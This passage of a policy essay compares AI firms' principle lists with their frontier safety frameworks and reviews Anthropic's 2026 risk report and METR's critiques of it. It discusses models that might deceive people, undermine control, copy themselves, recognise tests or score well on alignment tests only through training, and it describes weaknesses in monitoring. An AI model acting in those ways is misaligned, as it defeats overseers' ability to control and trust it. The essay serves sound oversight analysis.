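| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes, as misalignment | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research |
| xAI | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Naver | Yes | Misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic | Yes, as models that copy themselves and adapt | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated research |
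| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Indirectly | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Indirectly | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| Microsoft | Indirectly | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Amazon | Indirectly | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| Meta | No | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| G42 | No | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| NVIDIA | No, though a model's autonomy affects its risk category | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination |
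| Cohere | No | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |

Two of these entries are out of date. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in 2026, and misalignment is now the first danger it assesses in its risk reports. Meta introduced a new framework in April 2026 and reported that it had tested its Muse Spark model for loss of control. With those changes, half of the twelve developers address the subject directly. OpenAI's position is also less clear than it appears in the table, because its framework has a second tier of dangers, including models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, which OpenAI studies without attaching the same duties to them.

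More of the frameworks cover mass-casualty misuse than loss of control. All except Cohere's cover biological weapons, while none of the eleven company lists from 2016 to 2018 mentioned that customers might use a company's AI to build one. This is therefore the larger of the two changes in what companies will put in writing.

### The principle lists as they now read

Google replaced its 2018 principles on 4 February 2025. The new list has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google promises human oversight, rigorous testing and safeguards against harmful outcomes, but the new list, like the 2018 one, doesn't mention AGI, catastrophe or loss of control. Google also dropped its pledge not to pursue certain applications, such as weapons.

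That same day, Google DeepMind published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which for the first time covered the risk that a model might deceive people and undermine their control. Because the two texts came out together, a change of opinion can't explain the difference between them. Google's leaders must also have known about the difference, because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the revised principles, and that post discussed the framework.

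Microsoft's AI principles have the same six headings as in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, by then a senior Microsoft executive, announced a team to build superintelligence that would remain under human control. Ten years earlier he had called existential risk a distraction. Microsoft now discusses superintelligence in its executives' essays and advanced autonomy in its framework, but its principles include neither.

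IBM still says the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. It has added five "pillars" (explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy), and by robustness it mainly means resistance to attack. SAP has adopted the ten principles in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which include safety, security and human oversight. It therefore also adopted whatever omissions UNESCO's member states had made, much as the G20 did when it took up the OECD's principles in 2019.

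The headings of OpenAI's five principles of April 2026 (democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) sound more general than anything in its 2018 Charter. But under resilience, OpenAI predicts that very capable models will make it easier to create new pathogens. It also expects that it may sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems before it goes further. The principles describe the danger better than the Charter, which mentioned no specific catastrophe. However, they commit OpenAI to less, because it has dropped its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. They also mention AGI much less.

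| Company | Principle list in late 2026 | Step | Other documents that cover these risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Three headings, revised in 2025 | 2 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Microsoft | Six headings, unchanged since 2018 | 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| IBM | Three principles and five pillars | 2 | The White House and Seoul commitments it signed |
| SAP | UNESCO's ten principles | 2 | No framework |
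| OpenAI | Five principles, published in 2026 | Between 3 and 4 | Preparedness Framework |

Google and Microsoft fit the hypothesis that companies began naming these risks in a second type of document while their general lists changed little. IBM partly fits it, since it signed texts written by others but wrote none of its own. SAP has neither a framework nor a principle on these risks.

OpenAI is an exception because its general list covered AGI five years before it had a framework. Anthropic has no list quite like the others, but it also puts the subject near the front of a document for general readers. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Both companies were founded to work on advanced AI. The split between documents is much sharper at Google and Microsoft, which also sell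 advertising, office software and cloud storage.

### Why would a company keep two documents?

A company that doesn't build the most advanced models has an obvious reason not to discuss them. SAP sells business software and relies largely on other companies' models for its general-purpose AI. IBM builds its own models, but they are mostly small and made for business customers, which may be why it answered its Seoul promise with a summary of existing practices. This reason fits both companies well, but it cannot apply to Google or Microsoft, which have frontier frameworks because they develop the most advanced models.

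The two types of document also have different readers. Customers read the general lists, while regulators and outside evaluators read the frameworks because they need to know, for example, at what point a developer thinks its model could help a novice make a pathogen. Companies published their frameworks when governments asked for them, which is good circumstantial evidence that regulators mattered. The Seoul commitments set a deadline, and four large developers published in the last days before it. California and the European Union now require large developers to document how they manage these risks, but no government has asked companies to rewrite their general principles.

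Different teams may write a company's framework and its general list. OpenAI created a Preparedness team for its framework, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers worked on theirs, whereas a general list usually represents the whole company. But separate teams are a weak explanation at Google, where Hassabis was involved with both texts. No company has published an account of how it decided what to put in each document.

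Frameworks also go out of date much faster than principle lists. The version history on Anthropic's website shows three revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026, about five weeks apart on average. Microsoft has kept the same six headings in its principle list for eight years. Frequent revision is a sensible reason to leave thresholds and test procedures out of a principle list, but it doesn't justify omitting a one-sentence promise that the company will maintain control of its systems, because that sentence would not need revising every month.

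### What did the new documents change?

The frameworks have had their most visible effect on biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards because a model might have reached a threshold, without waiting for proof. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, in a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards are easy to observe, since the models refuse many questions on the subject.

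Work on misalignment started later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had until then come into force mainly to address misuse. The report was practice for obligations that might apply to future models. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had included this danger in its policy two years before it published a full argument about whether its models posed it.

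Companies can also weaken a framework. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that version 3 of Anthropic's policy had abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the main policy, with no binding rules on its internal use of models. In reply, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary.

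Flexibility is useful because a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the early frameworks were firmer than a statement of concern because they included a promise to stop. Even at the end of 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks. Amazon's and xAI's were among the four without them.

The US federal government still prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' lists avoided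 the word "superintelligence" in 2018, but it is now acceptable at a White House ceremony.

### Stating a risk and showing that it is under control

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in trying to demonstrate that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment alone takes up about 70 pages. It consists of eight numbered claims, which combine three lines of defence:

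- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- They are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that Anthropic has not discovered.
- If they were misaligned, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic's argument is like a bank saying that its staff don't know how to open the vault, don't want to rob it, and would be caught if they tried. The combined argument is stronger than any one part because a robbery would require all three to fail. But Anthropic does not claim equal confidence in each part. It considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. It also acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than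 it believes, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

METR examined this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training.

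Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Limited capability makes Anthropic's models safe only temporarily, since the company is working to make them more capable. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report, so outside criticism had some effect on the text.

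METR then reviewed the August report's treatment of the same subject, with much better access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done.

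Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true and would be a serious harm if the aim is to avoid a race. But the public still has METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

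### Who checks the checker?

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for the October review on misalignment, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company commented, and none affected a conclusion.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such arrangements cannot restrain a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors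 whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot make those supervisors leave.

The objection about authority is the most persuasive. Social ties might have made METR lenient, but it published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome. It also works with other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline next time.

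More authority would not solve the technical problem, which is that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company has made public claims covering all the important questions about the risk.

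She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that rival developers can copy methods that work and independent scientists can dispute the conclusions. That goes well beyond what any principle list or framework now requires. A scientist outside Anthropic can read that the company considers the risk from misalignment low, but does not have enough of the evidence to repeat the assessment.
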